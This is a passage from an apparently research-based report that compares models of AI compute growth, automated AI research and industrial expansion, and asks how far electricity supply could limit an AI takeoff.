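Later work by Epoch AI changed some of the assumptions. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that AI set off rapid growth more easily than they had expected. *Epoch impact report 2025* adds that the planner reinvests more than a fifth of output in AI even when it is unsure how many tasks AI can ever automate. Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published a run that varies the ceiling, the adjustment costs or the fixed factor. In its experience, the most important settings are the compute needed for full automation, the effective FLOP gap,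 and the returns to hardware and software research. It planned a sensitivity analysis to check this.

Readers can try other settings in a web version, but extreme ones can give unreliable results. The program searches for the best plan by making repeated small improvements, and it can stop at a poor one. Epoch AI suggests changing the settings slightly to check whether a surprising result holds. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the model as having over 40 parameters and optional extras that can make it "especially unstable". Lowering C_L far enough to represent a real power limit would take a user well outside the range for which Epoch AI chose its settings.

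### What the authors and reviewers thought was missing

The GATE paper acknowledges that the model's adjustment costs don't fully capture some constraints, and gives electricity provision as a leading example. It says that modelling such constraints explicitly could substantially change when and how widely companies deploy AI. The paper also discusses an option left out of the model, which was to let AI speed up technological progress in general. This could produce growth without limit, and the model would then have needed explicit limits on energy and raw materials.

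Other omissions affect energy less directly. The model has no market prices, so scarce electricity can't become more expensive and lead companies to use less of it. It also assumes AI software can do physical work without robots, which leaves out the electricity and materials needed to build and run them.

Epoch AI published two reviews along with the model. In one, the economist Ben Golub recommended publication and praised the model for taking physical limits and bottlenecks seriously, which he thought technology leaders often failed to do. He called the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a clearer justification of the formula for ordinary capital. His main concern was that the model holds fixed how well people and AI complement each other, though this will probably change as AI improves. He didn't test whether the energy ceiling affected the results, and his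 praise for the physical limits is hard to reconcile with the fact that the ceiling has little effect in the near term.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was more critical. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he objected that the model in effect ignores AI that works faster or better than people. The model's 95th percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He also noted that it doesn't separate compute for experiments from compute for training and serving, although he thought experiments used more than either. He had spent only about three hours on the paper and wasn't always sure how it handled these points.

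Greenblatt doesn't mention power, but one of his objections is relevant to it. He asks whether advanced AI could greatly speed up the construction of chip factories, which would reduce the penalty for building quickly. In the $11 trillion example, halving the timescale to one year would raise the power needed after five years from 60–160 GW to about 160–350 GW. Faster construction would therefore make electricity a more serious limit, but in GATE it only makes compute cheaper.

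## What do models of automated AI research assume about power?

In GATE, a planner decides how much computing hardware to buy. Other models focus on the research itself and estimate how quickly AI can improve AI software once it writes the code and chooses the experiments. In these models, compute either stays fixed or follows a path the modellers work out beforehand. An electricity shortage changes the results only if someone lowers that path, and the size of the change depends on how much the research relies on compute for experiments.

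### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

In the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, a fictional American company automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimates how much compute such a company would have. He starts from chip performance, which improves 1.35-fold a year for a given area of silicon, and chip production, which grows 1.65-fold a year. Together, these increase the world's AI compute about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading company's share also rises, so its compute grows faster, at 3.4-fold a year, to between 15 and 20 million H100-equivalents.

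Dean looks for limits in the chip supply chain. He expects factories to double their raw capacity for packaging chips and making fast memory each year, but lowers this to 1.65-fold growth because the work is getting harder. After 2027, he expects a shortage of silicon wafers to cut growth in production to about 1.25-fold. He calculates electricity use afterwards from the chips, rather than treating it as a limit.

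| End of year | World stock, H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent | Power for all AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 1,000 | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 18 million | 750 | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 40 million | 700 | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 100 million | 550 | 62 GW |

In 2027, for example, factories make 60 million H100-equivalents that need 550 watts each, which adds 33 GW to the previous year's 29 GW. Power grows 1.9-fold a year over the three years.

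Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use about 10 GW and all American AI about 50 GW. He expects total American generating capacity to be 1,350 GW by then, so these are 0.8% and roughly 3.5% of the total. The comparison makes the demand look easier to meet than it is, because many power plants stand idle for much of the year. 50 GW is about a tenth of what the country generates on average. Dean also expects total capacity to grow by only 70 GW, from 1,280 GW. If the American share of AI was the same at the start of the forecast, AI's demand would grow by roughly 40 GW over the same period, more than half of the growth in capacity. The forecast's chip count stays the same even if the new power plants open late, so power is an output of the forecast and has no effect on its compute.

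### How the forecast has held up

Epoch AI's later estimates allow a comparison for the end of 2025.

| | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, H100-equivalents | 18 million | About 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Growth of the stock during 2025 | 2.1-fold | 3-fold |
| Power for all AI chips | 15 GW | 30 GW |
| Growth of the leading company's compute | 3.4-fold a year | About 4-fold a year (OpenAI) |

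Dean's figure for the number of chips was only a little higher than an earlier count by Epoch AI, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) covered in January. But he expected only half as much power as Epoch AI now estimates. Most of the gap seems to come from the equipment around the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips alone would draw over 10 GW. Dean allows 1,000 watts for an H100 rated at 700, a multiple of 1.4. Epoch AI multiplies rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. Applied to 10 GW, these multiples give 14 GW and 25 GW.

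If the twofold gap persisted, Dean's 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 125 GW, including 100 GW in the United States on his assumptions. That 100 GW is as much as Epoch AI's researchers thought the country could supply for AI by 2030, and his forecast would require it three years earlier. The gap may be closing, though. Colossus 2 probably needs 670 to 800 watts per H100-equivalent, close to the 700 watts Dean expected for 2026.

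The leading company's compute also grew about as Dean expected. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's power capacity grew threefold a year, and more efficient hardware raised the growth in compute to fourfold. The compute figure is less certain. Epoch AI estimates chips from power, whereas Dean estimated power from chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the estimate assumes the power OpenAI added each year went to the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold that year.

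The largest training run may be behind schedule. Dean expected a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, four times the size of its predecessor, to finish in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds compute growth mostly on pace, but estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If the estimate is right, companies obtained the expected compute but used it for other things.

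Forecasters now expect slower growth later in the decade, mostly for reasons other than power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, reports that the AI Futures Project's 2025 estimates reached 435 GW of AI compute worldwide by 2030. Its own forecast, which follows forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, is about 370 GW by 2031, with annual growth falling from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. Europe 2031 attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest features on chips. It calculates that about 700 of these machines by 2031 could produce chips needing 780 to 870 GW, so 370 GW is feasible if half their capacity goes to AI.

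There is no similar check against electricity supply, although 370 GW is about a tenth of average world demand. Europe 2031 also assumes that building more data centres in Europe wouldn't change the world total, because chip companies already produce nearly as much as they can. Under this assumption, power affects where chips go but not how many are running.

### The compute series in the AI Futures Model

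*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that replaced the ones behind AI 2027. The model separates two skills that AI research needs, coding, which lets a project run experiments faster, and "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. It first estimates when AI could replace a project's coders, then when AI could match the taste of the best human researcher, and finally when AI becomes superintelligent.

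A reader who had discussed the model with its makers summarised the main equations in a comment. In slightly simplified form:

effective compute = training compute × S

growth rate of S = T × X / S^β

S is software efficiency, T is research taste, and X is experiment throughput, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Taste rises with effective compute, which creates a feedback loop.

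The modellers supply the leading project's compute as a series of values over time, with fixed percentages going to training, experiments and running the automated coders. The same reader asked why the model doesn't calculate the best split at each moment. One of the modellers replied that he had found it unclear what "best" should mean, since a company that only wanted the strongest model at the end of the year would put all its compute into experiments and then switch entirely to training. With fixed percentages, a power shortage would cut all three uses by the same proportion, whereas a real company could protect the most valuable one.

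Kokotajlo and colleagues list energy among the reasons growth may slow, along with chip production, investment and the recruitment of researchers. They don't say how much of the slowdown each one causes. With median inputs, the new model predicts a superhuman coder about five years later than the AI 2027 model did, and slower growth in compute and in the number of human researchers accounts for about one of those years. Power can therefore explain at most roughly one year of the delay, and probably much less.

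The modellers have also compared results with and without the slowdown. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. With slower growth in training compute and human labour, it would last from mid-2028 to mid-2030, ending about a year later. By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes an illustrative scenario in which one milestone is delayed by four years.

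In an exchange below the December post, the reader who summarised the equations noted that takeoff took 2.7 years with one setting for how coding ability grows and over four years with another. One of the modellers suspected that the second takeoff was longer because it began later, when compute was growing more slowly. He tested this by changing a different input until takeoff again began around the start of 2040, and it again took four years and two months. He later added that the inputs could also affect takeoff through the efficiency of automated coding, but he still guessed that compute growth mattered more. Slower compute growth therefore seems able to lengthen takeoff by a year or more, even though all the feedback in the model comes from software.

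The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) are now conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. The update gives government intervention to slow AI as an example of what this excludes. It is unclear whether the condition also excludes slow permits or a five-year wait for a grid connection, which are neither technical limits nor attempts to slow AI. If it does, the forecast dates are too early for a country with such delays.

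The model also now simulates the leading project's training run explicitly, because AI benefits from a better algorithm only after retraining. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and lets users test policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. A power cap that removed the same amount of compute would have much the same effect in the model. The compute series dates from December 2025, and Halstead says he now expects more capital spending than he did then.

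The modellers then adjust the results by hand for things the model omits, including automated chip research and production. Mainly because of chip automation, Lifland raises the probability that superintelligence follows within three years of full coding automation from 43% to 60%. Halstead caps takeoff length at two, five or ten years in many simulations. Both adjustments assume that AI would greatly expand the supply of compute, but neither includes an estimate of the electricity the extra chips would need.

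### When does software improve itself faster on fixed hardware?

Kokotajlo and colleagues single out one earlier model of software-only feedback, in which software improves while hardware stays fixed. The key parameter in that model, from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, is r, which measures how quickly returns to research diminish.

Suppose that doubling the efficiency of software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the last. There are twice as many researchers, so it takes only 0.7 times as long. If r is one half, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last and takes twice as long. In general:

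length of next doubling / length of last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

The doublings get faster if r is greater than 1, regardless of the number of chips. A company with more chips runs more AI researchers and completes every doubling sooner, but the ratio between the time one doubling takes and the time the next takes stays the same. A freeze on new power would therefore limit how fast the loop runs at the start, but wouldn't prevent it from speeding up.

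Davidson and Houlden estimate r mainly from how much the compute needed to reach a given AI performance has fallen over time. They adjust the estimate upwards because AI has also gained new abilities, and express all gains as increases in the number of researchers working in parallel. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this an unnatural unit, because they expect better taste to drive a software-only takeoff more than greater numbers. Parallel workers also slow one another down. In the AI Futures Model, having 100 times as many coders is equivalent to having the same number of coders work about ten times as fast. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* likewise concludes that limits on working in parallel could delay runaway growth even after AI research is automated.

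The AI Futures Model has its own version of the threshold, which applies once AI does all the research and its taste improves while coding and compute stay constant. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last. With the modellers' median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, each takes at most 0.7 times as long as the last, which is the ratio in the AI 2027 takeoff model, where compute didn't grow.

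These ratios greatly affect how long a takeoff lasts. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take less than ten months at a ratio of 0.7 but six and a half years at 1.2.

The median is also close enough to the threshold that small revisions can move it across. Lifland has raised his estimates of how quickly AI research taste improves and how far the best researchers outperform typical ones, partly because of forthcoming tests of research taste. With these new estimates and no other changes to the model, each doubling would take about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%. With Kokotajlo's estimate of how quickly taste improves, each would take about 11% less time than the last. The answer to whether AI research could accelerate on fixed hardware therefore depends on judgements about a skill that researchers have only begun to measure.

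### How much does research depend on experiments?

The main objection to software-only feedback is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If experiment compute stays fixed, additional AI researchers may have little to do except wait for results.

In the AI Futures Model, the elasticity of substitution between experiment compute and coding labour is about 0.87 (ρ = −0.155). With equal weights, unlimited labour could raise output nearly 90-fold, compared with fourfold in the earlier example. The modellers' 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour could speed up research is 2 to 201 times. At the low end, compute would limit automated coders almost immediately, while at the high end they could speed up research a great deal before it needed another power station.

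The interval is wide because there is little evidence. The reader who summarised the equations points out that all the estimates are about human researchers, for example how much faster they would work with ten times the compute or unlimited coders. It isn't clear that the same function applies to superhuman AI, which might find ways to run each experiment with less compute.

Compute remains important even if coding labour is unlimited. The model raises experiment compute to the power of 0.65 to allow for diminishing returns. With unlimited coders, halving a project's experiment compute therefore reduces its throughput by 36%, and a 90% cut reduces it by 78%.

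In the model, better research taste avoids this bottleneck because it multiplies throughput instead of being one of the inputs that produce it. If AI chooses experiments that are twice as informative, research goes twice as fast on the same chips. Fixed compute limits the gains from adding coders, but doesn't limit the gains from better taste in the same way.

Some readers doubted that research taste can improve so independently of compute. One argued that taste consists of rules of thumb learned from past experiments, which go out of date as research moves into new areas. AI could learn a lot from textbooks and experts at first, but would then need new experiments to keep its taste current. If this is right, scarce compute limits taste as well as throughput, and the model underestimates the effect of a power shortage.

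It is also unclear how far differences among human researchers can be extrapolated to AIs. The model assumes that researchers about three standard deviations above the median are 3.7 times as good at choosing experiments as a median researcher. By the same rule, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would be 50 times as good. The reader who calculated this figure had no idea whether such an AI could find ideas that much better.

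Lifland expects AI projects with vast amounts of labour to move to research that needs less compute, a shift the model doesn't allow for. There is some evidence that useful experiments can be small. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants cut the training time about 25-fold in under two years. Methods that work on small models may fail on large ones, so the speedrun is weaker evidence about frontier research.

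The AI Futures Project also gives a reason to think that compute for experiments already limits the pace of research. Technical staff at Anthropic reported that AI had sped up their coding by a median of two times. The modellers infer that research as a whole sped up by much less, because compute bottlenecks remain. The inference rests on a survey of opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits their decision to include experiment compute in the new model, which pushed back the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about another year.

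### What a freeze on power would do

With frozen power, compute still grows by about 28% a year as more efficient chips replace old ones. The equations above show how much difference this makes. With unlimited coding labour, and the same growth in training and experiment compute C:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β) × C^(m + 0.65)

With the December medians, the exponent is −0.067 on S and about 0.9 on C. Software progress therefore slows only a little as software improves, while extra compute speeds it up substantially. If compute grows 28% a year, progress keeps accelerating until software is improving about 27-fold a year. In the median case, research could therefore accelerate for some time under a hard cap on power, though it would gradually slow on fixed hardware.

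The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If m were 0.15 instead of 0.248, acceleration would stop at about threefold a year. The calculation also ignores the time needed to retrain AI systems and the model's upper limit on taste. It still shows that fixed hardware is a stricter assumption than fixed power, so a software-only model somewhat overstates the effect of a power freeze.

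A company can also give experiments a larger share of the compute it has. Dean expects the leading company to raise that share from 14% in early 2027 to 35% at the end of the year, while its total compute grows from 7 to 15 million H100-equivalents. Together, these changes increase experiment compute 5.4-fold. If the total stayed at 7 million, the larger share alone would increase experiment compute 2.5-fold, to a little under half the amount forecast for the end of the year. The company would free up that compute by training less and serving fewer customers.

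This reserve may be smaller than Dean assumed. He estimated that the leading company used 4% of its compute for experiments in 2024 and another 20% to generate training data. If experiments already take a third, as Epoch AI later estimated, reallocation could at most triple them, and only if the company ended all training and all service to customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a new tool that outsiders can use to follow estimates of how five leading developers divide their compute.

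Kokotajlo expects AI to take about one and a half years to go from automating coding to superintelligence, and Lifland expects about two. Both periods are too short for most new power stations to help. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of two to three years for a very large data centre or power plant costing $10 billion to $30 billion.

How much a power shortage matters depends mainly on how much AI can learn from each experiment. If better research taste keeps making experiments more informative without requiring many more of them, power affects how fast takeoff begins, and software improvements can drive most of the later progress. If taste improves only through running more experiments, the supply of compute limits how fast research can go once no more compute can be reallocated, and a power shortage slows the whole takeoff.

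## What do models find when energy has to be produced?

The supply of electricity, unlike the fixed factor in GATE, could grow if automated factories built more power stations. Growth modellers have estimated how fast an economy with such factories could reproduce itself, including its power stations. Energy modellers have estimated how much electricity data centres will use and whether the grid can supply it.

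### How fast can an economy rebuild itself?

The most detailed growth model here comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026) by djbinder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. The model starts after AI and robots have replaced all human workers, when labour is cheap and growth depends on how quickly factories, machines and power stations can produce more of themselves.

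An invented economy with two products, machines and electricity, shows the method. Suppose that:

- a factory able to make one machine a year consists of half a machine;
- making a machine takes a quarter of a unit of electricity;
- a power station supplying one unit of electricity a year consists of four machines.

To make 100 machines a year, this economy needs 50 machines in its factories. It also needs 25 units of electricity, and therefore another 100 machines in its power stations. If every new machine goes into expansion, 100 machines a year join a stock of 150:

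growth rate = 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67 per year

The 0.5 is the time in years that a factory takes to reproduce its own machinery. The 1 is the energy payback time, the time in years that a power station takes to generate the electricity that went into building it. At this growth rate the economy doubles about once a year, compared with every four months if electricity were free.

Part 1 applies the same reasoning to 398 industries, using American government tables for 2017 that record what each industry buys from the others. Two extra sectors make robots and run data centres. If x lists the output of every sector, then

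x = A x + D x + g B x

A gives the inputs each sector uses up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, B the equipment needed per unit of output, and g the growth rate. Only one value of g lets all sectors grow at the same pace, and it is the fastest rate the economy can sustain with these production methods.

| Included in the calculation | Growth per year, current hours | Growth per year, round-the-clock work | Doubling time, round-the-clock work |
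|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Plus construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Plus consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The cost of computers has little effect because djbinder estimates that one server with eight AI chips, drawing 12 kilowatts, can replace about 130 workers. At that rate, replacing the world's 3.6 billion workers would take about 330 GW, roughly a tenth of average world electricity demand. GATE's default settings, with today's algorithms and chips, imply 190,000 GW for the same number of workers, mostly because GATE assumes about 140 times more compute per worker. In a test in Part 1, making robots and computers ten times as expensive lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46. This is reassuring about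 moderate errors, but the test doesn't cover anything close to GATE's figure.

### Is electricity one of the sectors that set the pace?

In the fastest-growing economy, construction makes up 19.5% of output and machinery 17.1%, up from 4.7% and 1.1% today. Electricity isn't among the largest sectors, but a small sector can limit growth if it needs a lot of equipment. How much equipment electricity needs depends on how the economy generates it.

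| Source of energy, with technology expected in 2030 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, as today | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Wind | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as capital-intensive | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

These rates account for robots and computers but not for construction delays or consumption. An economy couldn't stay on the fossil path for long. djbinder calculates that doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. A fivefold increase would take more than that. Gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

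The headline results make only a small allowance for this. To account for both poorer ores and the move away from fossil fuels, they double the capital that mining needs, which lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70. A grid of solar panels and batteries would lower it to 0.45. Even that may be too high for a solar economy with current production methods, because the calculation includes only four hours of storage, which wouldn't run a factory through the night, and leaves out transmission and backup plants.

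*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* calculates a payback time for each sector to measure how much it limits growth. In an economy that has also scrapped offices and other things only human workers need, the payback time is 0.08 years for electricity and 0.11 years for oil and gas extraction. These are among the longest of any sector, but on their own they would allow growth several times faster than the economy's maximum of 1.15 a year. That maximum depends on many sectors together, and free energy would raise it only to about 1.5.

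With solar panels, the payback time for electricity rises to 1.6 years and the maximum growth rate falls to 0.48. Electricity alone would hold growth below 0.64, so it is clearly the main constraint in this case. But the size of the effect is uncertain. Switching to solar without storage cuts growth by 58% in Part 4 but by only 23% in Part 1, using 2023 technology.

### How long would the first doubling take?

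A maximum growth rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States doesn't have that mix, because it makes many consumer goods and few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* therefore follows the transition year by year. A planner chooses which industries to expand, while people go on consuming as much as they do today.

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because both industries start small compared with what fast growth requires. Utilities grow the slowest of the important sectors, because they are already large, which leaves less spare production to redirect towards them, and because expanding them takes a lot of equipment. With round-the-clock work, their output takes 2.4 years to double and another 1.4 years to double again. With current working hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years.

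Those times hold only if new equipment works as soon as it is made. With average delays of four to six months, the first doubling takes about four years even with round-the-clock work. If people also save only half of what the economy produces, the first doubling takes 4.3 years with a six-month delay, and the second takes another 2.3. Scrapping houses and shops for their materials would save a few months at most, because people still use most of these buildings and their parts are little use in a factory.

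Doubling American generation in four years means growth of 19% a year, not much above the 15% that Sevilla et al. expected for American data centres. However, their 15% applied to about 40 GW of data centre capacity, while doubling all generation would add 477 GW of average output. That is about 120 GW a year, compared with the 25 GW of gas capacity that the country added each year in the 2000s. A fifth of the new supply would provide nearly 100 GW for AI. So although utilities grow slowly in this model, AI companies could still obtain far more power than the 2024 forecast allowed, if they could outbid other electricity users, such as steelworks.

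The transition begins when robots can do all physical work, whereas the forecasts for AI research begin when AI can write code. A software takeoff lasting about two years could therefore end before the transition's growth begins.

### What happens to permits and grid queues?

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, djbinder considers how much faster the economy could grow by returning to older production methods that use less machinery, and by building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. The central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. At that speed, delays matter a lot, because a machine that starts work a year late misses more than one doubling.

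This calculation counts only delays from physical work. It assumes that advanced AI removes all regulatory and administrative time, and that construction proceeds as fast as the fastest projects so far. It also excludes backlogs for turbines and transformers, since these reflect the length of the queue rather than the time needed to make the equipment.

The two-sector economy gives a sense of how much this leaves out. If power stations start work L years after their builders commit the machines, the growth rate g satisfies

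g × (0.5 + 1 × e^(g × L)) = 1

The exponential appears because the economy was smaller when the builders set those machines aside. With no delay, growth is 0.67 a year, and a three-month delay lowers it to 0.60. New American plants wait five years on average for a grid connection. A delay that long would lower growth to 0.25 a year, so the economy would double every 2.8 years instead of every year.

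An automated economy might not have to wait five years. Factories could make more transformers, generators could supply factories without the public grid, and governments could change the rules. An estimate of the physical maximum can reasonably leave out permits, but the resulting growth rates are poor forecasts for any country that still requires them.

### Could a power system reproduce itself in weeks?

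Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, panels that last one year would be enough. Part 4 describes such a panel, a sheet of plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick that robots would unroll across the ground and staple down. The film would use perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that manufacturers don't yet produce at scale in this form.

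With iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the whole system would have an energy payback time of about ten days. Once the energy needed to build the factories and the construction delays are included, the system could double every 16 days at the fastest. For other layouts, the doubling time is between 9 and 23 days.

These figures are limits on the speed of growth, and reaching them would require several untested things to work. Researchers have run the batteries' catalyst for hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to last a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, though other sources or designs might replace them. djbinder developed the design with help from the AI model Claude and warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. He also thinks robots, vehicles and chips may be harder to multiply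 than solar panels, because their supply chains are much longer.

Land could be another difficulty. The film would deliver about 40 watts per square metre on average, so a 1 GW data centre would need 25 square kilometres of it, or about 34 including the extra film to charge the batteries. A desert has room for that, but the site would still need approval.

### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) reaches a similar doubling time with a less detailed analysis. In the first stage, AI directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories using current physical technology reproduce themselves about once a year. Nanotechnology could later produce very small machines that multiply much faster.

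The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate a doubling time of about a year, to show that it is probably not a month or a decade. Djbinder's later series also has a one-year doubling, but the two estimates aren't fully independent, since Davidson commented on drafts of that series.

A single doubling time also hides the fact that robots and energy output grow at different rates. In Part 2, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and settles into doubling once a year. With realistic construction times, energy output has only just doubled by then. Robots can therefore multiply for several years before the electricity supply grows much, partly because each robot draws only about one kilowatt.

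Davidson and Hadshar keep the growth rate of robots constant by leaving out resource constraints, which they guess won't be a bottleneck. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that no physical limit keeps the payback time of solar panels near a year, since duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, doubles in days. Part 4 supports this for an advanced technology, but not for panels sold today.

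According to Forethought, which published the work, the industrial explosion would begin after the intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly at first. It would later speed up AI progress by supplying more energy and compute, which extends the chip production loop to include power stations.

### AI as a customer in an energy model

Energy researchers start with the power system and add AI to it. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added an AI computing sector to the Global Change Analysis Model, or GCAM, which links income, energy, land use and emissions over decades. The electricity that AI uses in the United States is

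E = S × γ

S is the computation that customers demand, in FLOP, and γ is the energy used per FLOP, including cooling. In the baseline, each 1% rise in income raises demand by 2.5%, each 1% rise in the price of computation lowers it by 0.7%, and γ stays constant.

| Scenario | Result for US electricity |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with fixed efficiency | 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, about 10% of all US use |
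| Slow: chips improve about 180% per decade | Moderately below the baseline |
| Rapid: efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035 | Implausibly low, by the researchers' own account |
| Price response of 0.2% or 1.2% instead of 0.7% | Within 5% of the baseline |
| Income response of 3.5% instead of 2.5% | About 150% above the baseline by mid-century |

In the baseline, AI uses an average of 48 GW in 2030 and 95 GW in 2050. The 2030 figure is close to other forecasts. Growth of 3.5% a year from there would give the 2050 figure, but Ostrovsky thinks American AI data centres could need around 100 GW of capacity by the end of this decade.

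The Rapid scenario shows why GCAM projects such low long-run electricity demand. The scenario assumes that efficiency rises by about 34% a year, only slightly faster than the 28% Epoch AI has measured for AI chips. Actual electricity use has soared despite those gains, because better AI has attracted customers and investors. In GCAM, demand for computation depends on income and price but not on what the AI can do, so a large gain in efficiency mostly reduces electricity use.

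The amount of computation is also very small. At the baseline's efficiency, 420 TWh would provide about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Sevilla et al. expected for a single training run in 2030. The baseline uses about 18 times as much energy per FLOP as Meta's training of Llama 3.1. Part of the difference is probably because one source for the efficiency figure analyses scientific supercomputers, whose ratings use 64-bit numbers. Kim and colleagues then doubled the figure so that electricity use matched observed statistics. The error therefore matters less for the electricity results than for estimates of how much AI research the power could support.

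This model treats energy as a cost, with AI competing against other customers for electricity. Changing the price response hardly affects demand, so a moderately higher electricity price would do little to slow AI. Kim and colleagues suggest that the power system may come to limit computing, but they leave local grid constraints to future work.

### Data centres behind a grid limit

A limit on grid power does appear in a model from DNV, a Norwegian company that advises the energy industry. Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, in *Feeding the Machine* (2025), simulate data centres from 1980 to 2060 with system dynamics, a method that tracks stocks and the feedback between them. The stocks include the number of data centres, their computing capacity and their power capacity. Each year, companies want to build a certain number of new centres, and the share they can build is

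min(available grid power / power required, available chips / chip demand)

Demand depends partly on outside trends, such as the number of internet users, and partly on the price and quality of computing. Higher production makes chips cheaper and more efficient, which attracts more customers. When data centres strain the grid, investors expand it after a delay.

In the base run, the grid can add up to 15 GW a year, and this limit never binds. Data centre energy demand more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060, or about 4% growth a year. When Özgün and colleagues cut available grid power to 50% and then 25% of the base run, a shortage begins in the 2030s. AI data centres shrink roughly in proportion to the cut, while general computing is almost unaffected.

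Halving the energy efficiency of chips in the model raises costs and delays the replacement of old hardware. Halving the computing performance of each new chip greatly lowers total energy use, because computing becomes a worse product and customers buy less. Slower chip progress therefore wouldn't necessarily increase the strain on the grid. In the results, AI overtakes general computing in power capacity in the 2040s, but the abstract gives the 2030s for AI workloads, so the timing of the shortage may be less certain than the scenarios suggest.

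At recent growth rates, the 15 GW limit would constrain growth almost immediately, because another doubling of the world's 30 GW of AI capacity would add 15 to 22 GW in the United States. In the base run, the grid seems adequate mainly because data centres grow slowly.

### Why no model here covers the whole loop

| Model | What makes computing grow | What limits electricity | Effect of compute on AI's abilities |
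|---|---|---|---|
| djbinder's input-output model | Replacing human workers | Equipment, materials and physical delays | None |
| *The Industrial Explosion* | Robots and factories that reproduce | Resource limits set aside | Described in words |
| Kim and colleagues | Income and price | Price | None |
| Özgün and colleagues | Internet use, price and quality | A maximum addition each year | None |

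None of these models includes both an electricity supply that takes time to build and AI that improves with more compute. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE include the improvement but no power stations. The input-output model has power stations, but its technology stays fixed after automation, so extra data centres replace workers without producing better AI.

Under GCAM's baseline response to income, demand for computation would grow about 5% a year if American income grew 2% a year. If AI raised income growth to 30%, the same response would nearly double demand each year. Kim and colleagues' demand equation could therefore produce electricity demand on the scale of a takeoff, but only if the income growth came from another model.

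In a combined model, the takeoff and energy models would need to exchange information. The takeoff model would supply income growth and the demand for chips. The energy model would return the number of gigawatts available each year, given the plants already under construction and the wait for new ones. Chips or electricity, whichever was scarcer, would limit compute, and AI research would speed up or slow down accordingly. Returning only an electricity price would not be enough, because AI companies in GCAM hardly respond to price.

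## How much does a power limit slow takeoff?

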